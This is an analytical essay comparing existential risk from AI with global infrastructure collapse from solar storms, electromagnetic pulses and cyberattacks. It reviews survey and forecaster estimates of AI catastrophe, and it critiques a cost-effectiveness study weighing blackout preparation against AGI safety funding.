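Governments use broader categories than philosophers do. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers threats that could significantly harm human civilisation, and also those that could destroy critical infrastructure or cause it to fail systemically. Both blackouts would qualify as infrastructure failures, whether or not people recovered. A bloodless takeover that left the infrastructure working would qualify only if officials decided that losing self-government counts as significant harm to civilisation.

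RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, prepared under the Act, contains a figure that sorts threats partly by the geographic extent of their consequences. Grey and Segerie reproduce it with RAND's caution that the positions are qualitative. Geographic extent is a good way to distinguish a single HEMP from a worldwide solar storm, but it cannot distinguish a year-long worldwide blackout from permanent worldwide rule by AI.

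Other lists are organised by hazard. In December 2012 the US National Intelligence Council named an extreme geomagnetic storm as one of eight "black swans" that could change the course of global civilisation by 2030, according to Pry. In 2015, 187 members of the United Nations adopted the Sendai Framework for reducing disaster risk, which Avin and colleagues say was designed for natural disasters, not technological ones. On that reading, it would cover a blackout caused by a solar storm but not one caused by AI, even though the victims would need the same food and water. Avin and colleagues also think conventional disaster response is inadequate for threats that leave little time to react and no second chance, which describes an AI takeover better than a blackout.

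### Counting the same disaster twice

An AI-caused blackout can count as both an AI risk and an infrastructure risk. Grey and Segerie classify AI failures by severity. They call a failure that cuts off a region's power a local risk, AI-generated malware that cripples a nation's critical infrastructure catastrophic, and permanent disempowerment existential. Most national blackouts would fall short of their threshold for "catastrophic", which is 10% of the world's population, since only India and China have as many as 800 million people. Denkenberger and colleagues instead group threats by their effect and count cyberattacks among the causes of lost electricity and industry.

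Suppose the expected long-term loss is 2 units from solar storms and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, 3 from AI-caused blackouts and 4 from AI takeover. The true total is 9. Adding the total for AI (7) to the total for infrastructure collapse (5) would give 12, because the AI-caused blackouts would be counted twice.

Classifying AI-caused blackouts differently can also change the ranking. AI is ahead by 7 units to 2 if they count as AI risks, but infrastructure is ahead by 5 to 4 if they count as infrastructure risks. Anyone comparing the two threats should therefore say which category includes AI-caused blackouts, or list them separately.

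Even when losses are counted correctly, remedies can overlap. Food plans and AI safety might both reduce the harm from AI-caused blackouts, so their benefits don't simply add up. If food plans halved the loss from every blackout, they would prevent 2.5 units of loss. If AI safety halved the loss from both kinds of AI disaster, it would prevent 3.5. Together they would prevent 5.25 units, not 6, because whichever came second would have less loss from AI-caused blackouts left to prevent.

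### Choosing a remedy

Classifying catastrophes by their effects favours measures that work whatever the cause. The EMP Commission recommended such an "all hazards" strategy. According to Pry, a grid that could survive a nuclear EMP would also survive lesser threats, including solar storms, bad weather, sabotage and cyberattacks, or at least suffer much less from them.

Protection against HEMPs could plausibly also work against solar storms, since both drive harmful currents through transformers. It is much less likely to work against cyberattacks. A surge arrester can protect equipment from a sudden high voltage, but it can't block a false command from a hijacked control system. Blackouts caused by a HEMP and a cyberattack have the same effect on people, but the threats reach the grid in different ways and so require different protection.

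Measures that help after the power has failed depend less on what caused the failure. Avin and colleagues make the same point about asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars, all of which could block sunlight, so a single plan for producing food without much sun might help with any of them. They add that a measure isn't a priority just because it covers several threats, since its cost, its effectiveness and the likelihood of each threat also matter. Food plans for a blackout would similarly cover solar storms, HEMPs and AI attacks on the grid, but would do almost nothing about a bloodless AI takeover that left the food supply intact.

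Liu and colleagues point to remedies that involve no new technology, such as laws and institutions that make society less fragile. They also worry that an easy technical fix could give politicians an excuse to ignore harder problems, and that a remedy for one risk could create another. For example, using AI to restart a grid faster after a solar storm would make the utility more dependent on AI.

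## How likely is each, and can the estimates be compared?

Researchers can put both threats on one scale by estimating the expected loss from each:

expected loss = chance of the event × share of long-term potential lost if it happens

Suppose, using invented figures, that a global blackout has a 20% chance of happening this century and would destroy 2% of humanity's potential, while another disaster has a 1% chance and would destroy all of it. The expected loss is 0.4% from the blackout and 1% from the other disaster, or two and a half times as much. If the lasting loss from the blackout were 5% instead of 2%, the expected losses would be equal.

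Published estimates often cover different parts of this calculation. Survey estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment are already close to an expected loss, because they include permanence. A forecast that another Carrington storm has a 12% chance per decade covers only the trigger. It leaves out the chance that the storm would cause a permanent catastrophe, so it isn't directly comparable with a 10% estimate for AI.

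### AI estimates from before 2025

The most quoted figures are Toby Ord's personal estimates, in his 2020 book, of the chance that various threats cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He put the total at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the total is close to the 19% chance of extinction before 2100 that risk experts gave in a 2008 survey. Both figures are subjective, so the agreement shows that some specialists shared a view but doesn't show that they were right.

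Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his explanation that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude", and raises the concern that people might anchor on them anyway. If the numbers show only the order of magnitude, his 1 in 10 estimate for AI could mean anything from about 3% to 30%.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book came out, Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen and that existential risk from climate change had fallen. He saw both good and bad changes in AI. The leading systems were now language models, which are not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. But the largest companies on Earth had begun racing to build more powerful ones. He expected that people would be able to turn language models into agents, and developers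 have since done so, which makes the shift to language models less reassuring.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to replace one person's judgement with a group's. The 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presented the results in 2023.

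The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as high, according to The Economist's summary, quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years, the figures were 2.1% and 12%.

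Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction according to the superforecasters, and 25% according to the experts. These ratios are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about whether anyone would survive it.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through the question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 160.

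Larger surveys of AI researchers don't select people for their views on risk. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was how likely further progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

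### What has changed since

The same team repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The doubling probably overstates how much opinion moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. In the new survey, 51% did across all three wordings combined, just enough to put the median at 10%.

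The sample has weaknesses too. The researchers invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. They think the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the places where the researchers found participants. Although the results are new, the answers predate the AI agents and security incidents of 2026.

AI progress has also been faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of AI catastrophe, but the evidence is indirect, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think people will keep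 control.

The newest expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel used the tournament's definition of AI catastrophe, so its forecasts cover mass death, not extinction or disempowerment. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the 2100 figure as 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

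| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Within 100 years | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
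| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% |

(All but Ord's are medians.)

These rows do not form a trend, because the people and the questions differ from one to the next. Some other recent surveys are even harder to compare with them. In a study by the MIT FutureTech research group, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to prove catastrophic without further mitigation, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. LEAP's threshold is 800 times that number of deaths. The researchers also warned against adding the 24 probabilities,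 since the categories overlap.

Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on the threshold chosen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer between 40% and 60% from an audience asked a version of the 2023 question before a public debate on AI risk at Harvard. In a Svenska Dagbladet survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors at Chalmers gave 60–80% by 2050, while others thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak or declined to give an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worries them and found little of the alarm that dominates the headlines. This doesn't rule out substantial risk estimates,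 because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

AI models now make such forecasts too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The Forecasting Research Institute's four-model ensemble gave a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the LEAP experts' figure. These forecasts are hard to interpret because the models learned from human writing, which presumably includes these same surveys. Their agreement with AI researchers is therefore not independent confirmation.

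### The question nobody seems to have asked

None of these surveys appears to have included separate questions about EMP, solar storms or the loss of infrastructure. The tournament's main subjects were AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. LEAP's 2026 questions on major risks covered catastrophes from AI and from any cause, along with smaller AI accidents, cybercrime, authoritarianism and government restrictions on AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes of extinction covers topics from asteroids to particle physics but does not list EMP or solar storms.

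The closest estimate comes from LEAP, which asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert thought this 62% likely, but an event that kills 50 people is far smaller than a global loss of infrastructure. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

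Because of this gap, nobody can compare the two threats using the same forecasters, and forecasters differ greatly from each other. If a cautious engineer gives a 1% chance of permanent collapse after a solar storm, and a worried AI researcher gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, the difference might come more from the people than from the threats. Having one panel answer both questions would remove much of that problem, since a person who exaggerates one danger may well exaggerate the other.

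The median expert in LEAP's forecast gave a 10% chance that a catastrophe of any cause would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. A consistent forecaster can't give a blackout of that severity a higher chance than all causes together, so the panel's median for such a blackout could not exceed 10%. Subtracting the 5% for AI doesn't lower this limit to 5%, because medians can't be subtracted that way and blackouts caused by AI might count in both the AI and blackout estimates. The limit also doesn't apply to a global blackout that kills fewer people but still damages humanity's future.

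### What the numbers rest on

Storm forecasts have the firmest basis, because instruments have measured hundreds of storms and anyone can check the calculations. But when David Roodman fitted two curves to the same record, they gave chances of a Carrington event that differed more than fiftyfold.

Natural extinction risks in general have a longer record. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that researchers have used the survival of the genus *Homo* to calculate that natural threats cause extinction with a probability below 1 in 870,000 a year. That is less than about 0.01% per century, far below most estimates for AI. But he also reports a caution that such estimates ignore how natural threats interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. This caution applies especially to solar storms. A storm could do little to people who had no power lines, so we can learn almost nothing from hundreds of thousands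 of years of survival about what one would do now.

Estimates for HEMP depend on what leaders intend, and their intentions can change before any record shows it. In his 2020 book, Ord called war between great powers this decade "almost unthinkable". After Russia invaded Ukraine, he wrote that the situation had become much worse than anyone had anticipated.

Forecasters of AI risk have to judge systems that do not exist yet. One way to test them is to check their predictions of nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall. Their record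 therefore gives no good reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%.

Wording can also change answers by decades. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines were 50% likely to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years found in an earlier comparison of this kind. The two questions are so similar that researchers with settled opinions should not give such different dates.

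Estimates for blackouts and AI differ less than they appear to, because the physical record helps estimate only the chance of a storm. Whether the damage would spread worldwide and whether civilisation would fail to recover are matters of judgement, as they are for AI.

### Are such numbers worth using?

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these forecasts do harm because people assume that a percentage comes from a tested method. The essay accepts forecasting in general but objects that nobody has a validated model of AI existential risk. It also argues that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, and that a bare number is not such a reason.

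Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues had similar doubts. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0 to 10%, and that his team was sceptical of how useful such predictions are for making policy or reducing risk. The team instead worked out what an AI system would need to kill everyone. That approach gives officials something to watch for, and some of the measures Vermeer recommends, such as reducing nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance, make sense whatever the probability is. The approach is less useful for dividing a fixed budget between AI safety and preparations for a blackout.

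Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly. Harford also points out that attention to these figures may distract people from other dangers. Infrastructure loss is at a disadvantage here because it has no well-known probability estimate.

The best argument for using the numbers is that anyone who funds work on one threat instead of the other has already made a comparison, and writing it down lets other people find the mistakes. Rough numbers can also show which disagreements matter. Suppose global infrastructure collapse has a 5% chance this century (another invented figure) and an AI catastrophe counts as a total loss of humanity's potential. Dividing the estimated probability of AI catastrophe by 5% then gives the share of that potential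 that infrastructure collapse would have to destroy for the expected losses to match.

| Estimate for AI | Lasting loss at which a blackout would match it |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics in the adversarial collaboration) | 2.4% |
| 0.38% (tournament superforecasters) | 7.6% |
| 3% (tournament AI experts) | 60% |
| 5% (AI researchers, 2023) | 100% |
| 10% (Ord; AI researchers, 2024) | Impossible |

The tournament's figures cover only extinction, so they leave out other ways AI could ruin the future, and the estimates have different deadlines. The table is still informative because the gaps between the estimates are so large. If Ord's figure for AI is right, this blackout is the smaller risk whatever the evidence about recovery shows. The sceptics' estimate for AI is low enough that a lasting loss of 2 or 3% from the blackout would match it, so the ranking would then depend on how good a rebuilt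 civilisation would be.

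## Which preparation does more good per dollar?

The next dollar may do more good on the smaller of two risks if funders have put billions into the bigger one and almost nothing into the smaller. Denkenberger and colleagues tested this idea in their 2021 study. They estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar would save if spent on preparing for the loss of electricity and industry, and how much it would save if spent on AGI safety, meaning research on how to keep AGI from causing a catastrophe.

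### What the money would buy

The programme they costed would not keep the power on. It would help people survive and cooperate once the power had failed.

About $5 million would pay for a backup radio network. Ten shortwave stations could exchange messages across oceans, and 4,000 simpler receivers, each connected to a laptop and a printer, could print the messages they received. About 80% of the world's people could reach one of these receivers within a day without a motor vehicle. The equipment would stay unplugged from the grid to protect it from a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). The first broadcast would tell people that there was a plan and no need to panic.

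The programme would also pay for instructions on making water safe, keeping warm, building wood stoves, making farm tools from scrap and converting cars so that horses or cattle could pull them. Researchers would test the instructions on untrained people and rewrite them where necessary. Governments would decide in advance where city dwellers should go and who would take them in. Denkenberger and colleagues thought this planning might cost between $1 million and $30 million, about the same as similar plans for disasters that block sunlight.

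They estimated that the whole programme would cost about $30 million, less than half a cent for each person alive. They rejected storing years' worth of food as too expensive. They took Pry's figure of roughly $20 billion for hardening the US grid against solar storms and HEMPs, and scaled it up to about $100 billion for the world. Protection against cyberattacks would cost more.

Hardening looks much worse per dollar, even though it could prevent the blackout altogether. On the more cautious of the study's two sets of estimates, a $50 million programme would prevent about 3% of the lasting loss from a global blackout. Perfect hardening would prevent all of it, or 33 times as much, for 2,000 times the money, so each dollar would do about a sixtieth as much long-term good. A government might reasonably pay for hardening anyway, since this calculation leaves out the deaths and economic damage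 that hardening would avoid.

### Two sets of estimates

The study uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which each input is a range instead of a single value. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times, so the answer is also a range.

Denkenberger and colleagues ran the calculation with two sets of inputs. Model 1 relies mostly on Denkenberger's own estimates and a conference poll. Model 2 uses estimates by Anders Sandberg, one of the study's four authors, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both models cover global infrastructure loss and a smaller disaster that disables a tenth of the world's industry, such as a Carrington-type storm, a single HEMP or a conventional world war.

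| Input (mean) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of global loss each year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 40% | 3% |
| Chance of a 10% loss of industry each year | 3% | 0.4% |
| Long-term potential lost if it happens | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the programme prevents | 12% | 5% |
| Cost of the programme | $30 million | $50 million |
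| Years for which it stays useful | 25 | 20 |

(The study's text gives 0.4% instead of 0.03% for the potential lost in model 2's smaller disaster. The range it lists for this input, 0.001% to 0.1%, implies about 0.03%, and only that figure fits the published results.)

Denkenberger and colleagues knew of no numerical estimates of the chance of a global cyberattack or several HEMPs. They suggested that a complete loss of industry might correspond to extreme solar events like those of the first millennium, which they estimated have about a 0.1% chance of happening each year. That is close to Sandberg's figure, but nobody knows whether such events could destroy power grids.

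For AGI safety, they adapted a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt, and Daniel Dewey. They raised the cost of employing a researcher, dropped one of the original calculation methods, and estimated the contribution of an additional researcher instead of an average one. These changes roughly doubled the estimated value of AGI safety and made it much more uncertain. They then assumed that the field would receive $3 billion and estimated the value of the next dollar after that. Models 1 and 2 use the same estimate for AGI safety, so an error in it would affect both.

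### The results

The table compares AGI safety with the next dollar spent on the infrastructure programme, the average dollar, and the last dollar needed to complete it. The ratio is the mean long-term good from a dollar of preparation divided by that from a dollar of AGI safety. The confidence is the share of simulation runs in which preparation did more good per dollar.

| Dollar spent on preparation | Model 1 ratio | Model 1 confidence | Model 2 ratio | Model 2 confidence |
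|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 5,000 | Over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Average | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Last | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

In both models, the next dollar does more good if spent on infrastructure than on AGI safety. For the last dollar, infrastructure is still ahead by 20 to 1 in model 1, but AGI safety is ahead by 20 to 1 in model 2 when the means are compared.

The study measures long-term value, so these results mean little to someone who cares mainly about people alive now. It gives a range of $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved in the present generation for AGI safety, but leaves the equivalent figure for infrastructure to future work. As a rough estimate, if a global loss would kill a billion people (an invented figure) and the programme would prevent 3% of those deaths, Sandberg's other inputs imply that it would save about 540,000 expected lives over 20 years, at a cost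 of about $93 each. Preparing for a blackout could therefore be good value even for someone who gives no weight to the distant future.

### Why the next dollar counts for so much

The gap in value between the next dollar and the last comes from assuming logarithmic returns. The idea, set out in Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*, is that a field contains many separate problems, some far harder than others. If the problems are spread evenly across the scale of difficulty, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones, each doubling of total spending brings the same benefit.

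Cotton-Barratt models the benefit as a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the money spent. If *R* is the total spent so far, the next dollar is worth *k*/*R*, where *k* is a constant for the field. If the total were ten times as large, the next dollar would do a tenth as much good.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that people had spent about $0.1 million directly on preparing for the loss of industry, nearly all of it at ALLFED. The next dollar is then worth *k*/0.1, or 10*k* per million dollars. After another $30 million, it is worth *k*/30.1, or 0.033*k* per million. The whole $30 million is worth *k* × ln(30.1/0.1), or 5.7*k*, an average of 0.19*k* per million. The first of those dollars is therefore worth about 53 times the average, and the last about a sixth of it.

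The same rule shows how much to spend under each model before switching to AGI safety. Model 1's ratio is 5,000 when $0.1 million has been spent, so it falls to 1 at about $500 million. Model 2's ratio starts at 20 and falls to 1 at about $2 million. Both models support starting the programme, but model 2's mean values support only a small part of it.

The case for infrastructure preparation rests almost entirely on how little is spent on it. AGI safety's assumed $3 billion is 30,000 times the $0.1 million spent on preparation. If both fields have logarithmic returns, doubling the money for AGI safety would do 6 times as much good as doubling the money for preparation in model 1, and 1,500 times as much in model 2. Preparation does more good per dollar only because doubling its budget takes $100,000 instead of $3 billion. When Denkenberger and colleagues posted an earlier version on the Effective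 Altruism Forum, they wrote that AGI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics* repeated the point after publication.

The result also depends on what counts as money already spent. Denkenberger and colleagues say that some of the necessary work has already been done by organic farmers and by Open Source Ecology, a project that publishes designs for essential machines. They suggest this work could be worth tens of millions of dollars. The next table changes only the amount already spent and keeps the average value of the programme the same.

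| Money already spent | Next dollar compared with AGI safety, model 1 | Next dollar compared with AGI safety, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million (published result) | 5,000 | 20 |
| $1 million | About 900 | About 3 |
| $10 million | About 200 | About 0.6 |

If $10 million of earlier work counts, AGI safety is the better use of money from the first dollar in model 2. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that some very cheap steps have still not been taken, such as collecting instructions for making farm tools and giving them to governments and people with disconnected shortwave radios. That is a good argument for those steps, and a better one than the formula provides.

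Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic rule can break down at the beginning of a field, and a field that has received only $0.1 million has barely begun. Taken literally, the formula gives the first dollar infinite value. It also assumes that a field consists of many separate problems, but a radio network is useful only once someone has built much of it.

The study's inputs give another reason for doubt. In model 1, the first $0.1 million prevented about 0.1% of the loss from a global blackout, or 1% per million dollars. The planned $30 million would prevent 40%, a slightly higher average of 1.3% per million. Yet under the logarithmic rule, the next dollar would prevent loss at a rate of around 70% per million, some 70 times the rate achieved so far. In model 2, the increase is about a hundredfold. Returns could jump like this if research is worth little until someone distributes the results,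 but they would then be rising at first, which the rule does not allow. If the next dollar were only as good as the average one, the ratios would be 100 in model 1 and 0.2 in model 2.

### Multiplying the inputs

The simplest way to check a complicated model is to multiply its mean values and see what they imply. The calculations below use the study's numbers but do not appear in it.

In model 1, global loss has a 0.3% chance of happening each year and would reduce humanity's potential by 16%, an expected loss of 0.048% a year. In model 2, the chance is 0.09% and the reduction 7%, an expected loss of about 0.006% a year. Over a century, the expected loss is nearly 5% of humanity's potential in model 1 and about 0.6% in model 2. Neither total is absurd, although the first is about half of Ord's estimate for AI.

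Model 1's figures for the smaller disaster, which leaves 90% of the world's industry working, are much harder to believe. A 3% chance each year of losing 13% of humanity's potential gives an expected loss of 0.39% a year. At that rate, humanity would lose about a third of its potential within a century, twice Ord's estimate for all existential risks combined.

Both numbers look too high. A 3% chance each year means about three such disasters a century. The Second World War probably qualifies as one in the past hundred years, but two more are hard to name. Few people would say that the war permanently destroyed 13% of what humanity could achieve. It is also strange that losing a tenth of industry should reduce humanity's potential by 13% when losing all industry reduces it by 16%.

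The 13% came from a survey of researchers about a different disaster, a 10% shortfall in food. Denkenberger and colleagues used it because the two disasters could overlap, and because either might lead to nuclear war. They also point out that people in a rich country without power would probably have to eat far less meat, which could free enough grain to prevent a shortfall, in which case the survey answer is a poor guide to the blackout.

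This mistake, if it is one, does not reverse model 1's result. Each year, the programme would save 0.019% of humanity's potential by reducing the harm from global loss (40% of 0.048%) and 0.047% by reducing the harm from the smaller disaster (12% of 0.39%). The total is close to the study's published mean of 0.07%. Dropping the smaller disaster removes about 70% of the benefit, so the ratio falls from 5,000 to about 1,500 for the next dollar and from 20 to about 6 for the last dollar.

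The 40% figure matters more. A reduction that large would be extraordinary value for half a cent a person. If the programme instead prevented 3% of the loss, as Sandberg estimated, the ratio would fall to about 110 for the next dollar and about 0.4 for the last. Whether to finish the programme therefore depends mainly on how much radios, instructions and plans would help, which no experiment has tested.

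### What the poll can tell us

The 16% and 40% figures come from the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. After a presentation, the audience estimated how much of humanity's potential a global loss of industry would destroy, first with current preparation and then after about $30 million of spending. They could choose less than 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, or 10% to 100%.

Denkenberger and colleagues replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two ends. For the top range this is about 30%. Half the audience chose that range, so it supplies about 15 of the 16 percentage points in the mean. The poll did not record where in the range their estimates fell. The overall mean would have been about 6% if they had all meant 10%, and about 51% if they had all meant 100%.

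The 40% is even less reliable, because it depends on people moving from one range to another. Someone who thought the programme would reduce the loss from 12% to 9% would move down a range, and the model would record a fall from 30% to 3%. The model would record no benefit for someone who expected a fall from 90% to 12%, because both figures are in the same range.

It is also unclear what people were estimating. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how a percentage loss of "far future potential" relates to existential risk. A 16% loss could mean a 16% chance that civilisation never recovers, or a certainty that it recovers but is 16% worse. These have the same expected value but call for different preparations, and people in the audience may well have interpreted the question differently. Another reader asked whether the numbers were derived from the study's reasons for a failed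 recovery, such as exhausted fuel. A co-author replied that they came from the survey. The study's most important input is therefore based on opinions about recovery rather than a model of it.

The reply described the people polled as existential-risk researchers, but the paper describes them only as an audience that included many people who knew about existential risk. They had also just listened to a talk on the subject, which could have influenced their answers.

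### Probably better, but worse on average

In Model 2, the average dollar of preparation has a 76% chance of doing more good than a dollar of AGI safety, but it does only a fifth as much good on average. Both results can hold because AGI safety does so much more good in some of the remaining cases that its average is higher.

Suppose one charity always does 1 unit of good, while a riskier one does 21 units 24% of the time and nothing otherwise. The steady charity does more good in 76% of cases, but the risky one averages about 5 units, so the ratio of the steady charity's mean to the risky one's is about 0.2.

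The payoff from AGI safety is more uncertain than the payoff from preparing for infrastructure collapse. In the simulation, 90% of the AGI safety results fall between 0.008 and 5 trillionths of humanity's potential per dollar, while Sandberg's estimates for preparation run from 0.1 to 8 trillionths. On a log scale, the middle of Sandberg's range is about four times as high. But if his results follow a lognormal distribution, as his inputs do, their mean is about 2 trillionths. If that is 0.2 times the mean for AGI safety, the AGI safety mean is about 10 trillionths, which is higher than 95% of the AGI safety results. The mean is that high because of a few draws in which safety research is extremely effective.

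A funder who wants to do the most expected good should follow the ratio of means, just as one compares risks by expected loss. The percentage of wins gives a narrow victory the same weight as an enormous defeat. In model 2, a funder who follows the means stops after about $2 million, while one who follows the percentage of wins might continue to about $50 million.

Denkenberger and colleagues consider the percentages more robust than the ratios, and they are probably right. The mean for AGI safety depends on the extreme end of a distribution that nobody can check, and a slightly different shape could make it several times larger or smaller. But the percentages answer a less useful question, and robustness is a weak reason to prefer them. A funder can reasonably act on the two measures where they agree, as they do for the next dollar, at least if the logarithmic rule is roughly right. Where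 they disagree, it makes more sense to pay for a small part of the programme first, such as testing the instructions on untrained people, and see how well it works before funding the rest.

### Who made the estimates, and how robust are they?

In response to the concern about ALLFED's interest in the result, the researchers say that two of the four authors have also published on AGI safety and that one of the models uses opinions from outside the field. They conclude that the results are representative.

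The first part of this answer doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because someone can publish on AGI safety and still want ALLFED to be funded. The second part is weaker than it looks, because the outside opinions went into model 1, which is far more favourable to ALLFED's work than Sandberg's estimates are. The strongest point in the researchers' favour is that they published model 2, since a group that only wanted a convenient answer could have left out inputs that make most of the programme worse value than AGI safety.

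ALLFED's summary of the study by Denkenberger and colleagues, still on its website in July 2026, gives a 50% to 88% probability that spending "an average of $40 million" is more cost-effective than AGI research. The study gives those figures for the last dollar and higher ones for the average dollar, so ALLFED has understated its own result.

An early draft of the paper stated with 99% to 100% confidence that money was better spent on preparing for the loss of industry than on additional AGI safety work. A forum commenter called such confidence "crazy" and asked the authors not to claim it unless they meant it. An author explained that the software had rounded up to 100%, and the paper now attributes the confidence to the models. It also warns that uncertainty about the models themselves would probably lower the figure, since the 99% chance that this preparation is the better use of money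 assumes that the ranges, the logarithmic rule and the AGI estimate are all sound.

To test the results, Denkenberger and colleagues moved several inputs at once to the unfavourable ends of their ranges. AGI safety became the better use of the next dollar only after seven such changes in model 1 and four in model 2. They called the conclusion "quite robust".

That is generous for model 2, because three of the four changes are enough to reduce the ratio from 20 to about 0.9. Cutting the useful life from 20 years to 5 divides the ratio by 4, cutting the yearly chance from 0.09% to 0.05% divides it by 1.8, and cutting the share of loss prevented from 3% to 1% divides it by 3. The fourth change sets the cost at $5 million, which is the low end of Sandberg's range and an odd choice for a pessimistic test.

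If the three inputs were independent, the chance that all of them were this unfavourable would be about 1 in 8,000. But one person estimated all three, and if he was too optimistic about one, he may have been too optimistic about the others. The test also left the AGI side and the money already spent unchanged, and it covered only the next dollar. In model 2, the last dollar fails without any pessimistic changes.

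### What has changed since 2021?

The estimates predate most of the progress that has made AI catastrophe a mainstream concern. Updating them properly would take a new model, but the effect of changing an input is easy to work out because most of the inputs multiply together.

Higher estimates of AI risk strengthen the case for funding AGI safety. The median estimate among AI researchers doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. If the true risk is twice what the 2021 model assumed, and research can still reduce the same share of it, every ratio in favour of preparation halves. Researchers can also now study systems much closer to AGI than any that existed in 2021, which may make their work more productive.

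More money for AI safety has the opposite effect. The $3 billion total was a projection. If the field has passed that point, researchers have probably solved the easiest problems. Under logarithmic returns, a total of $9 billion would triple the ratios, and $1 billion would cut them to a third. An updated comparison should start with the total spent on AI safety, counting only research that reduces catastrophic risk, since companies also describe ordinary product testing as safety work.

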